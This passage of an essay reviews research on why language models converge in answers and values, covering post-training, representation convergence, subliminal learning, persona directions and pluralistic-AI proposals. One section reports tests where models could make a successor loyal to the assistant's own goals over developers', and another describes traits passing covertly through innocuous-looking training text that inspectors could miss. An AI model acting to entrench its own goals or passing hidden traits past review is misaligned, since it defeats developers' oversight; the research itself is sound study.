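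Post-training is an obvious possible cause, since it reduces the variety of a single model's answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested when answers become alike in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, using models whose developers had published versions from each stage of post-training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which models learn to imitate sample conversations, and became only slightly more similar in later stages. In these models, at least, training on raters' preferences can't be the main cause, because it comes after the first stage.

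Fortier and colleagues then looked for the same preferences in base models. They gave three of them the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and let them continue. The metaphors varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." to the beginning, as an assistant might, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The base models evidently already had strong preferences, which appeared when they wrote like an assistant.

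In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues trained Llama on about a thousand sample conversations, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model never adopted that comparison, and 48% of its metaphors included a river. Their conclusion that this kind of training can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong, because the model did adopt the sandwich comparison once the training data included five to seven copies of it, and companies train on far more than a thousand examples.

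These results explain repetition within a model better than agreement between models. The three base models disagreed on one comparison, with a river in one and a thief in the other two, but all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Overlap in their training text could explain these shared preferences. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also suggests a cause broader than one company's methods. It found that 15 small models made similar errors when estimating quantities, and that models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the similarity, but the wording of the questions might explain more.

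None of these studies directly tests the effect of training on other models' outputs. Such training does happen, since the makers of SEA-LION and Apertus both used Qwen models in post-training. Other models' outputs may also affect base models, because recent training text includes a lot of chatbot writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. Researchers could test the effect directly by training two otherwise identical models, one of them only on text from before chatbots were common, and checking whether that one agreed less with other companies' models.

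### Whether models are converging on the truth

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network turns its input into. Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them, so capable networks end up with similar ones.

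"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether vision models and language models represent the world in similar ways, using Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, it found the other images that a vision model represented most similarly. For the image's caption, it found the other captions that a language model represented most similarly, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the images the vision model had picked. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its results matched those of the vision models. Shared training text can't easily explain this, because many of the vision models were trained only on images.

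Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the similarity comes from the size of the networks. They paired captions with the wrong images to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and larger networks still scored higher. After correcting for this, they found that capable models increasingly agree about which things are close together, but measures of the overall arrangement, which depends on how far apart things are, no longer showed a clear trend towards convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend, so convergence in the overall arrangement is still an open question.

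*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more similar before training (0.864 on one measure) than after it (0.612). It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data rather than a common representation of reality. But it used a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the high score before training may be partly an artefact.

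Even if the hypothesis is right about representations, it can't explain most of the agreement described above. The models in Kim and colleagues' study agreed on false answers, and a river isn't the one correct metaphor for time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models might choose the same wrong answer. Shared training text, with its influence brought out by similar post-training, is the more plausible explanation, but researchers haven't yet separated the effects of text that people wrote from the effects of text that other models wrote.

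### What a count of models leaves out

In another experiment directly relevant to technical diversity, Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, programs that combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they compared the forests only with one another, the forests didn't seem alike at all. The similarity became visible when they added other kinds of program, including small neural networks, to the comparison.

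The studies of chatbots have no such outside comparison, because every system in them is a language model. They show that having many suppliers doesn't guarantee variety, which supports Hui's distinction between many products and many technologies, but not that the technology causes the sameness or that a different one would remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues' results with prompts suggest that much simpler changes would remove some of the sameness.

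Similar writing is also weak evidence of similar values. One reply might tell the daughter that her father should move to a care home for his safety, and another that he should stay at home to keep his freedom. The replies share a topic, a format and most of their words, so an embedding model would probably rate them as similar despite their opposite advice. Two replies that both put safety first could be rated less similar if one was a checklist and the other a letter. Chinese and American models can therefore advertise a phone case in the same words and still describe Hong Kong's opposition politicians very differently.

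To compare models' values, researchers would need to record which option each model recommends and what would change its recommendation. Measuring shared errors doesn't compare values either, because it requires an answer key, and nobody has one for the care-home question.

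## Following a value through a model's training

Comparing models from different countries and companies can't show which part of their development produced a particular value, because the models differ in too many ways at once. Researchers can learn more by training copies of one model that differ at a single stage, then asking every copy the same questions.

### Sample conversations and preferences

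*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' values through post-training. The researchers took 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. A model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the topic's 50 questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

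The researchers started from base models in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the first stage of post-training, they trained each model to imitate sample conversations from one of two datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca contains instructions and replies that a language model generated.

The two datasets had different effects on the same base model. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the rise happened in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way as the models, since 72% of the WildChat replies that Bhatia and colleagues sampled on their topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca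 replies were supportive. The stance on immigration is therefore located partly in the sample conversations, in the causal sense. People generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so van de Poel's condition that somebody must have intended the value would be hard to meet here.

In the next stage, the models learned from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods. PPO uses a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. DPO is the method used in Montreal, and SimPO is a simpler relative that does without DPO's copy of the original model. The researchers conclude that this stage rarely changes a model's values. Their own figures for UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, are less tidy:

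| Change in probability of a supportive answer | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

SimPO's 0.18 on immigration is larger than Alpaca's 0.15, which Bhatia and colleagues count as a real effect of the first stage. Most of the changes are smaller than WildChat's, but some are too large to call "minimal".

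The best explanation for the small changes is that the preferred and rejected replies mostly take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. Suppose two replies to the care-home question both tell the daughter that the decision about her father is hers, and a rater prefers the warmer one. Training on that preference makes the assistant warmer but does little to change its assumption that the decision is the daughter's, because both replies share it.

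To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting replies as preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not raise it. PPO's penalty for drifting probably explains its result, because a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. When they marked the opposing replies as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Preference training can change a model's values a good deal if the paired replies express different values and the method allows large changes.

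### What the base model brings

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining aside. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied which of its effects remain after later training. Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model further on people's preferences. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama favoured words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom".

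The researchers then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preferences. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. The same lean already appeared in the word probabilities of the base models.

Scoring single words is very different from giving advice about an elderly parent. Still, the result complicates the view that people's preferences enter a model during post-training, because the reward model that stands in for the raters also adds preferences that didn't come from them. The comparison can't show what in Llama or Gemma is responsible, since the two differ in pretraining text, tokenizer and design.

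Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one version and badly for the other. Each model then played an AI assistant choosing between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

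| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote the extra documents to match particular test questions, so the fall from 45% to 9% partly reflects preparation for those questions. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence because those scenarios had no matching documents. The difference also persisted after both models went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the good examples.

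Oddly, the model pretrained on more text about badly behaved AI behaved better after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in later training. Whatever the reason, the effect of the pretraining text depended on the training that followed.

This is good evidence that pretraining text can be a source of values, but the values studied concern how an AI should behave towards the people in charge of it. The researchers did not vary how much text about filial duty the models read. The models were also small, and pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run.

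### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

The visible content of the training text matters in all these experiments. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where it doesn't, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Researchers told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every reply that referred to the trait and trained a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. The student never received the instruction about owls, but it came to share the teacher's preference for them.

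*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before training, wolves appeared in 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers to questions about its favourite animal. After training on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, they appeared in up to 50.4%.

The effect is fragile. The student model that reached 50.4% had trained under Qwen's usual system instructions, and its figure dropped to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed those instructions before asking about animals. They also found the effect only with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Researchers also disagree about which models show it. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal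 Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got some of their strongest results from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Cloud and colleagues had consistent results with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher passed on the trait mainly when it and the student began as the same model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the two share a starting point, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs will on average move the student's parameters towards the teacher's (as summarised by Chauhan and Shah, 2026, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*).

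An invented model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both start at 0. The model's preference for owls is *a*, and the number it outputs is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 1, so it outputs 1 instead of 0. A student with the same starting point is then trained to output 1 too. Both parameters contribute equally to the output, so training raises them equally until *a* = *b* = 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for owls, although it was trained only to match the teacher's number.

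A student from another base model writes *b* − *a* instead. Training it to write 1 moves it to *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.5, which weakens its preference for owls.

The general rule uses gradients, which are lists of how much an error would change if each parameter went up slightly. For one small step of size η,

change in trait error ≈ −η (g_trait · g_copy),

where g_trait is the gradient of the student's error on the trait and g_copy is the gradient of its error in copying the teacher's outputs. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total is positive, learning to copy the numbers also teaches the trait. It is positive for the first student and negative for the second.

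In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured this total in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on digits. The student started with the same random parameters as the teacher had, and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit during training, yet it recognised 55% of them on average in a standard test, where guessing would give 10%. The total was positive on 78% of the training steps, though usually tiny. When the researchers removed the part of each step that also helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

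*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the student's first step, and real training takes many. Distance from the starting point also matters. When Chauhan and Shah trained a teacher in larger steps, its parameters ended up further from where they began. That teacher still recognised 95% of digits, but its student did no better than chance.

Hadley and Gultepe think the numbers carry no meaning, not even a faint one. A cat-loving model might have written more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and any model could pick up an association like that. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. They conclude that the signal runs largely through accidental connections in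 a particular network, which a network with a different history would not have.

Models can belong to the same technical lineage without starting from the same parameters, as Qwen and Llama do, which predict tokens with similar architectures. Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for the similar answers that different companies' models give, unless the companies secretly built on the same base. It is also unlikely to have transferred Alibaba's values to the Qwen edition of SEA-LION, whose teacher was a much larger Qwen model, because networks of different sizes can't start from the same parameters.

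It matters more when a company uses one version of an assistant to write training text for another version with the same base. An inspector could read all of that text, find nothing about parents or families, and still not be able to rule out that it passed on a preference for individual choice. The inspector might also test for the wrong trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can take on a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, so it is unknown whether a view as complicated as one about family duty would pass between models in this way. The models may not always need to share a base. In a different set-up, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a separately trained model of the same family picked up a trait just as well.

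### Directions inside the model

At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations when a model shows some trait, record them again when it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and adding more or less of it while the model runs often strengthens or weakens the trait without changing any parameters. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues called such directions persona vectors and used them to monitor and control character traits. They found that post-training can shift a model's activations along these vectors, often in ways its developers didn't expect.

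The number lists pass on traits through such a direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, computed the direction that an instruction to love an animal adds to the teacher's activations. The teacher's numbers no longer passed on the trait when they removed this direction but kept the instruction, and did pass it on when they added the direction without the instruction. The student had learned a closely matching direction, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the trait. In another test, adding OLMo's directions for various traits to OLMo made it worse at predicting the number lists that a Qwen model had written under the same traits. This fits the failure of traits to pass between different base models, because each model represents the same trait differently.

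Models also have directions for broader traits than a favourite animal, such as how closely a role resembles an ordinary AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. The roles' activations differed most along a direction that was similar in all three models. Roles that resemble an ordinary assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, were at one end, and characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as a model's average activations when it behaves normally minus its average activations when it plays roles.

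They then changed the models' position on this axis. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more readily adopt the characters they were asked to play. When asked to play an economist, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model developed in China, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often made the models sound mystical or theatrical. Pushes towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a villain. In Qwen and Llama, preventing the activations from falling below a typical level on the axis cut such answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

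The axis partly predates post-training. Lu and colleagues derived it from finished assistants and applied it to the Gemma and Llama base models, which had not been trained as assistants. When pushed towards the assistant end, the base models more often continued "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often described a religious purpose. This suggests a possible source for the reply about the father. Counsellors in many countries learn to tell clients that a decision is theirs, and a model whose assistant character draws on counsellors in its training text might reproduce that habit. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, and their axis measures which character a model is playing, not that character's views on what a daughter owes her father.

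A second direction in Qwen and Llama separates "collective" from "individual" roles. Neither end has much to do with whether a family should decide together, although the labels sound even closer to the care-home question. The roles at the collective end include a swarm and a hive, and those at the individual end include a teenager and a procrastinator.

A model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to their normal position when users asked for help with code, but moved away from it when users were emotionally distressed. A daughter who writes late at night, exhausted and upset, might therefore be talking to a somewhat different character than she was that morning, although the model's parameters are the same.

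### Four places to look for one value

These experiments locate values in training text, in post-training, in the starting parameters and in directions inside the model.

| What researchers changed | What they kept the same | What they saw change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text (Tice and colleagues) | Architecture and post-training | Choices in AI safety scenarios |
| Sample conversations (Bhatia and colleagues) | Base model | Stances on topics such as immigration |
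| Starting model (Christian and colleagues) | Preference data and training method | Scores for words about relationships and individual goals |
| Activations along a direction (Lu and colleagues) | All parameters | Willingness to leave the assistant role |

The answers need not conflict, because each describes a different point in one process. Pretraining text shapes the parameters from which post-training starts. Post-training then changes how strongly the model uses certain directions, which in Lu and colleagues' case were already partly present. When the daughter's question arrives, the activations move along some of those directions and lead to the reply. An engineer could change the reply at any of these points. Changing the activations directly is quickest, but it doesn't explain how the model acquired the direction.

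These results also don't show how the four stages rank in importance, because the experiments measured different things and the size of each effect depends on how much the researchers varied that stage. If every child in a country attended identical schools, schooling would explain none of the differences between adults, however much it had taught them. In *Value Drifts*, preference training appeared to have little effect when the two replies in each pair expressed similar values, but it had a large effect, at least with DPO, when they expressed conflicting ones.

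The same reasoning applies to everything the experiments never varied, including the training method. Every model in them is a neural network trained by adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce an error. The experiments therefore can't measure what that method contributes to a model's values, and they bear only on location in the causal sense. The theorem about teachers and students also depends on this kind of training, because it describes what one gradient step does to the parameters. It doesn't apply to an advice program made of hand-written rules, which has no gradients.

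## Proposals from AI researchers for many models

Experiments that track a value through training change one model at a time and keep the method fixed. Since 2024, several groups of AI researchers have proposed using many models, or at least many voices, instead of one. Their proposals differ mainly in how much the models would share.

### Small community models attached to a large one

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to add missing perspectives to a large model without retraining it, since outsiders can't retrain most commercial models. They further trained six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, each on news or social media posts with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant. These "community models" comment on a question, and the large model uses their comments to answer it.

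How the large model uses the comments depends on which of the 2024 roadmap's three forms of pluralism the operator wants. For Overton pluralism, all six models comment on the daughter's question about her father, and the large model combines their comments into one reply. For steerable pluralism, she names a perspective, and the large model picks the comment that best reflects it as the basis for its reply. If she asks for a Confucian answer, the large model has to choose among comments from six models trained mostly on American news and Reddit.

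For distributional pluralism, the large model reads one comment at a time and gives its probabilities for the possible answers after each. The program then takes a weighted average,

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆,

where dᵢ is the large model's distribution after reading comment i, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. Suppose there were only two communities, with 60% and 40% of the population. If the large model gives the care home a probability of 0.8 after the first comment and 0.3 after the second, the result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

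The comments helped most where the large model had been doing badly. One test asked whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. With community models, the accuracy of Meta's post-trained Llama 2 13B rose from 21% to 52%, and ChatGPT's from 60% to 73%. Without the "either" cases, ChatGPT improved only from 84.0% to 85.5%. On GlobalOpinionQA's survey questions, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between ChatGPT's answers and people's fell from 0.435 to 0.316. Another test listed the values relevant to a situation and used a program to check how many of them a reply reflected. Coverage rose by 28% and 50% over the best alternative for the two main models, but ChatGPT's replies still reflected only 29% of the values.

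The large model writes the final answer in all three modes. When Feng and colleagues checked how well it summarised the comments, they counted a comment as covered if it supported at least one sentence of the reply. Even by this lenient standard, the replies covered only 51% of the comments. About 34% of the sentences had no basis in any comment, so the large model had added them. Feng and colleagues reasonably think such additions can supply perspectives that the community models leave out. But if the reply to the daughter ended by assuring her that the choice is hers, the large model could easily have added that sentence. The community models have even less influence in the distributional mode, where all the probabilities come from the large model.

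The system is easy to extend. Adding a model trained on descriptions of Asian cultures reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding one trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced it in Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, without worsening the fit for other countries. An organisation that could not pretrain a language model might be able to do this kind of tuning, but it would still need whoever runs the large model to add the new one. Asia is also much too broad a "community" for a question about what one family owes a father.

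Later methods have mostly dropped the community models and returned to a single model. A review by Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, lists five methods that handle all three forms of pluralism, three of which involve no training. One of the three, *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), has a model play different roles instead of training a model for each community, and uses Modular Pluralism as a comparison. Demographic Pluralism, which also relies on one unmodified model, matched survey answers more closely than Modular Pluralism did. Shetty and colleagues call it "paramount" to have a single foundation model that is pluralistic.

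### Differences at every stage of production

In *Model Plurality*, Lu and Van Kleek (2024) argue that pluralistic AI should do more than diversify the values of individual models. They identify four levels of production at which developers could introduce differences: data, architecture, training method and ecosystem. They worry that similar models favour some values over others, reinforce arbitrary biases and "homogenize the very ontologies with which we think". The rootless tree that Haghighi and colleagues got from GPT-4o is a small example of the last problem. If every image generator draws trees without roots, users can't avoid the omission by switching to another company's product.

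Lu and Van Kleek also look at the incentives that maintain homogeneity at each level. The models that countries have built for themselves show how strong such incentives can be:

| Level | What could differ | What kept the national models alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | A model could learn from the writings of one tradition | Web text is plentiful, and adding some local text to an imported model costs far less than starting again |
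| **Architecture** | Developers could use something other than a transformer | Transformers already work, so the Swiss team changed theirs only for efficiency and stability |
| **Training method** | Developers could replace next-token prediction or preference training | Ready-made conversations and other companies' models make the usual method cheap |
| **Ecosystem** | Communities could own and run their own models | Most can't afford to, and imported models come with their makers' licences |

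Lu and Van Kleek's most distinctive aim is for new values to emerge. They hope that meaningfully different models would let human values keep evolving. A model that matches a survey can at best reproduce the opinions people held when they answered it, and might even slow changes in opinion if millions of people consult the model.

This aim is attractive, but it is unclear how to achieve it. Changing an architecture may do nothing for anybody's values. The Swiss changes to a formula inside each layer, for example, probably did nothing for Swiss values. Nobody could test for a new value in advance, because it wouldn't be on any existing questionnaire, and some new values would be bad. Of the AI researchers' proposals, this one is the closest to Hui's technodiversity, since it extends to architecture and training method. But it is still limited to machine learning, so it has no obvious place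 for an advice program made of hand-written rules or a map that residents correct themselves.

### The polychrome quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) try to explain why people's values should stay different, which neither of the previous two proposals does. Five of the six researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. The quilt metaphor comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than to getting a clearer view of some deep truth.

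Leibo and colleagues think much AI alignment research depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. An example of such research is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They replace the axiom because, they say, some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have.

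Leibo and colleagues argue that people who disagree live together by relying on conventions, norms and institutions. Strangers obey the same traffic laws, and opposing parties in a legislature follow its procedures. Appropriate behaviour depends on the setting, so an assistant for comedy writers can risk a joke that a technical support assistant can't. They think a single system that had to behave acceptably everywhere would be bland, even if it were capable of doing every job. They therefore want many specialised systems that adapt to their setting and to continual feedback, and follow norms set by the communities that use them. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over these systems.

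The roadmap's surveys start from individual preferences. Writing under a forum version of the essay, Leibo and colleagues say instead that social conventions, norms and institutions cause people's personal values, which is close to the Confucian view that norms come before wants. An assistant run by the father's church could follow the church's norms about elderly parents, and one run by a hospital could follow the hospital's. But the daughter may not belong to the church, and the two assistants might give opposite advice, so the family would need another way to settle the matter. Leibo and colleagues would presumably leave this to negotiation and habits of compromise.

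A commenter on the forum objected that coherent extrapolated volition doesn't impose agreement on anyone, because it only acts where human values already agree. Leibo and colleagues replied that somebody has to estimate where they agree, and that from inside a culture, people can't easily distinguish the rules all cultures share from the ones peculiar to their own. To an outsider, the result would look like an imposition. The reply is a sound objection to any actual attempt to carry out Yudkowsky's idea. It is also a problem for the quilt, which depends on procedural norms that its defenders believe are widely held, because they too are judging from inside a culture.

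Another commenter thought that some practices are simply atrocities, and that people should oppose a community that considers them essential to its culture rather than compromise with it. In the essay, Leibo and colleagues answer that pluralism doesn't mean anything goes. They accept condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but defend these condemnations as practical principles that protect coexistence rather than as timeless truths. This defense covers atrocities that threaten the peace but is less convincing for those that don't, since a community may be peaceful only because its weakest members can't object. Leibo and colleagues themselves list coercion and inertia among the things that keep a society stable.

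The technical side of the proposal is more modest. Leibo and colleagues say that one general foundation model could serve as the template for all the specialised systems. Its provider would maintain basic safety limits, and other developers would adapt their copies to particular settings. All the specialised systems could therefore derive from the same model, with one company setting limits that apply to all of them.

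### Training many models on their joint output

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, give a practical reason to want several models. As AI-written text spreads, later models learn from the output of earlier ones. A model trained repeatedly on its own output loses information and repeats its errors, which researchers call model collapse. Hodel and West tested whether several models trained on their combined output would degrade less.

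The researchers used groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. Each group began as copies of one small pretrained model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2, each with about 125 million parameters. They divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among the models in each group, so a single model got everything and each of sixteen models got 50,000 tokens. After training on its share, each model wrote continuations of text passages. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the group's output, divided it equally among the models and trained them again, repeating the process for ten rounds.

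After each round, they measured every model's perplexity on Wikipedia text written by people,

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

The single model did best at first because it had the most data. Its running average stayed the best for three rounds with OPT and two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the best average with both kinds of model. The groups of sixteen started badly but improved over time. When Hodel and West used a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, groups of sixteen had the best ten-round average. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in each round reduced the collapse, especially for the single model, but more models were still better in the long run.

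Hodel and West suggest two reasons. A model learns little from its own text, which reflects what it has already learned, whereas another model's text may contain information it has lost. Splitting the data also gives each model less to train on, which helps once the data has become bad. Only the first reason involves diversity, but further tests led them to conclude that the amount of training data alone couldn't explain the differences between groups.

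They measure diversity with a formula from ecology,

D = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ),

where wᵢ is each model's share of the total. Four models with equal shares give D = 4, and all the experiment's groups had equal shares. If one of four models had 97% of the users and the others had 1% each, D would be only about 1.2. A market with dozens of suppliers could therefore be close to a monoculture by this measure, even before counting how alike leading models' answers already are.

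The experiment is weak evidence about values. Its models differed only because they were trained on different random samples of Wikipedia, and they were tested on how well they predicted more Wikipedia. None of them represented a community with its own view of old age. The models were also tiny, although the benefit grew with model size. The experiment does show that having many models can be useful even when they share a lineage and are judged by the same standard.

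Hodel and West want governments to require more openness about training, monitor how similar models are, and eventually subsidise models that use less common data or serve minority communities. They point to American tax exemptions for credit unions, which help keep different kinds of lender in business.

### Several voices on one screen

Using several models doesn't guarantee that the daughter will notice any difference between them. In their paper on interfaces, Ghosh and colleagues warn that pluralistic alignment can still end in a single voice if the interface presents only one. In Modular Pluralism's summarising mode, for example, six models comment but she reads only one reply.

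One remedy would be to print the six comments, much as Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several personas. Their mock-up has a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. They borrow the idea partly from online games, where a group succeeds only if players with different roles share what each can see. They expect users to think harder when they aren't given a finished answer. Three to five personas is probably the practical limit, judging by role-playing games in which one player controls a whole party.

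The evidence Ghosh and colleagues review is mixed. In an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025), groups of AI agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, and younger and less educated people were more susceptible. Four advisers who all told the daughter to put her own life first might therefore be worse than one. In a creativity experiment by a team led by a different Lu (2024), one agent switching between personas did worse than several agents in discussion. This raises doubts about an interface whose personas typically all run on the same model. Ghosh and colleagues review existing research and list design choices to test. They acknowledge that most work on pluralistic AI has relied on automatic scores or expert ratings instead of studying ordinary users.

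With this layout, the daughter also has to reconcile the voices alone. Her father and brothers could read them too if the family had a shared account of the kind Hui and Halpin designed, so the two interface changes could work well together.

### What stays shared, and at what cost

The proposals run from those that keep nearly everything in common to the one that would keep the least:

| Proposal | Base model | Training method | Interface | What differs |
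|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Usually one | One | Several voices on one screen | The persona each voice plays |
| Feng and colleagues | One large model, and one Mistral model behind all the small ones | One | One voice | The text used to tune each small model |
| Hodel and West's experiment | One | One | None | Each model's share of the data |
| Leibo and colleagues | Possibly one | Not specified | Presumably one for each setting | Norms, feedback and authority |
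| Lu and Van Kleek | Several | Several | Not specified | Data, architecture, training method and ecosystem |

Lu and Van Kleek's four levels don't include hardware, and the other proposals don't address it either. This omission may limit even the most ambitious of them. Most large models run on graphics processors, which are very fast at multiplying large matrices, so an architecture that relies on other operations would be expensive to train. Even developers with different data and owners would therefore have a strong reason to choose similar designs.

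The proposals further down the table need more computing. Extra personas add computing only when a user asks a question, and Modular Pluralism adds a few small models. Separate pretraining needs far more. Hodel and West kept the total budget fixed by giving each model less data, which made the models in larger groups worse at the start. If sixteen communities each pretrained their own large model, they would need sixteen times the computing of one. Each would also have to repeat the safety testing or, like the makers of SEA-LION, leave it to users. A daughter asking about her father's medicines could easily get worse help from a weaker model that shares her family's values than from a strong one that doesn't.

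Separate systems could also divide the public over facts. Leibo and colleagues don't assume that people will converge even on factual questions, because they think standards of evidence vary between cultures as other norms do, though they allow that better information can settle some disagreements. If assistants adapt to their communities' standards of evidence, the daughter's might give her one estimate of the risk of another fall and her brother's might give him a different one. The siblings could reach an arrangement despite disagreeing about duty, but that would be much harder if they couldn't agree on how likely their father was to fall again.

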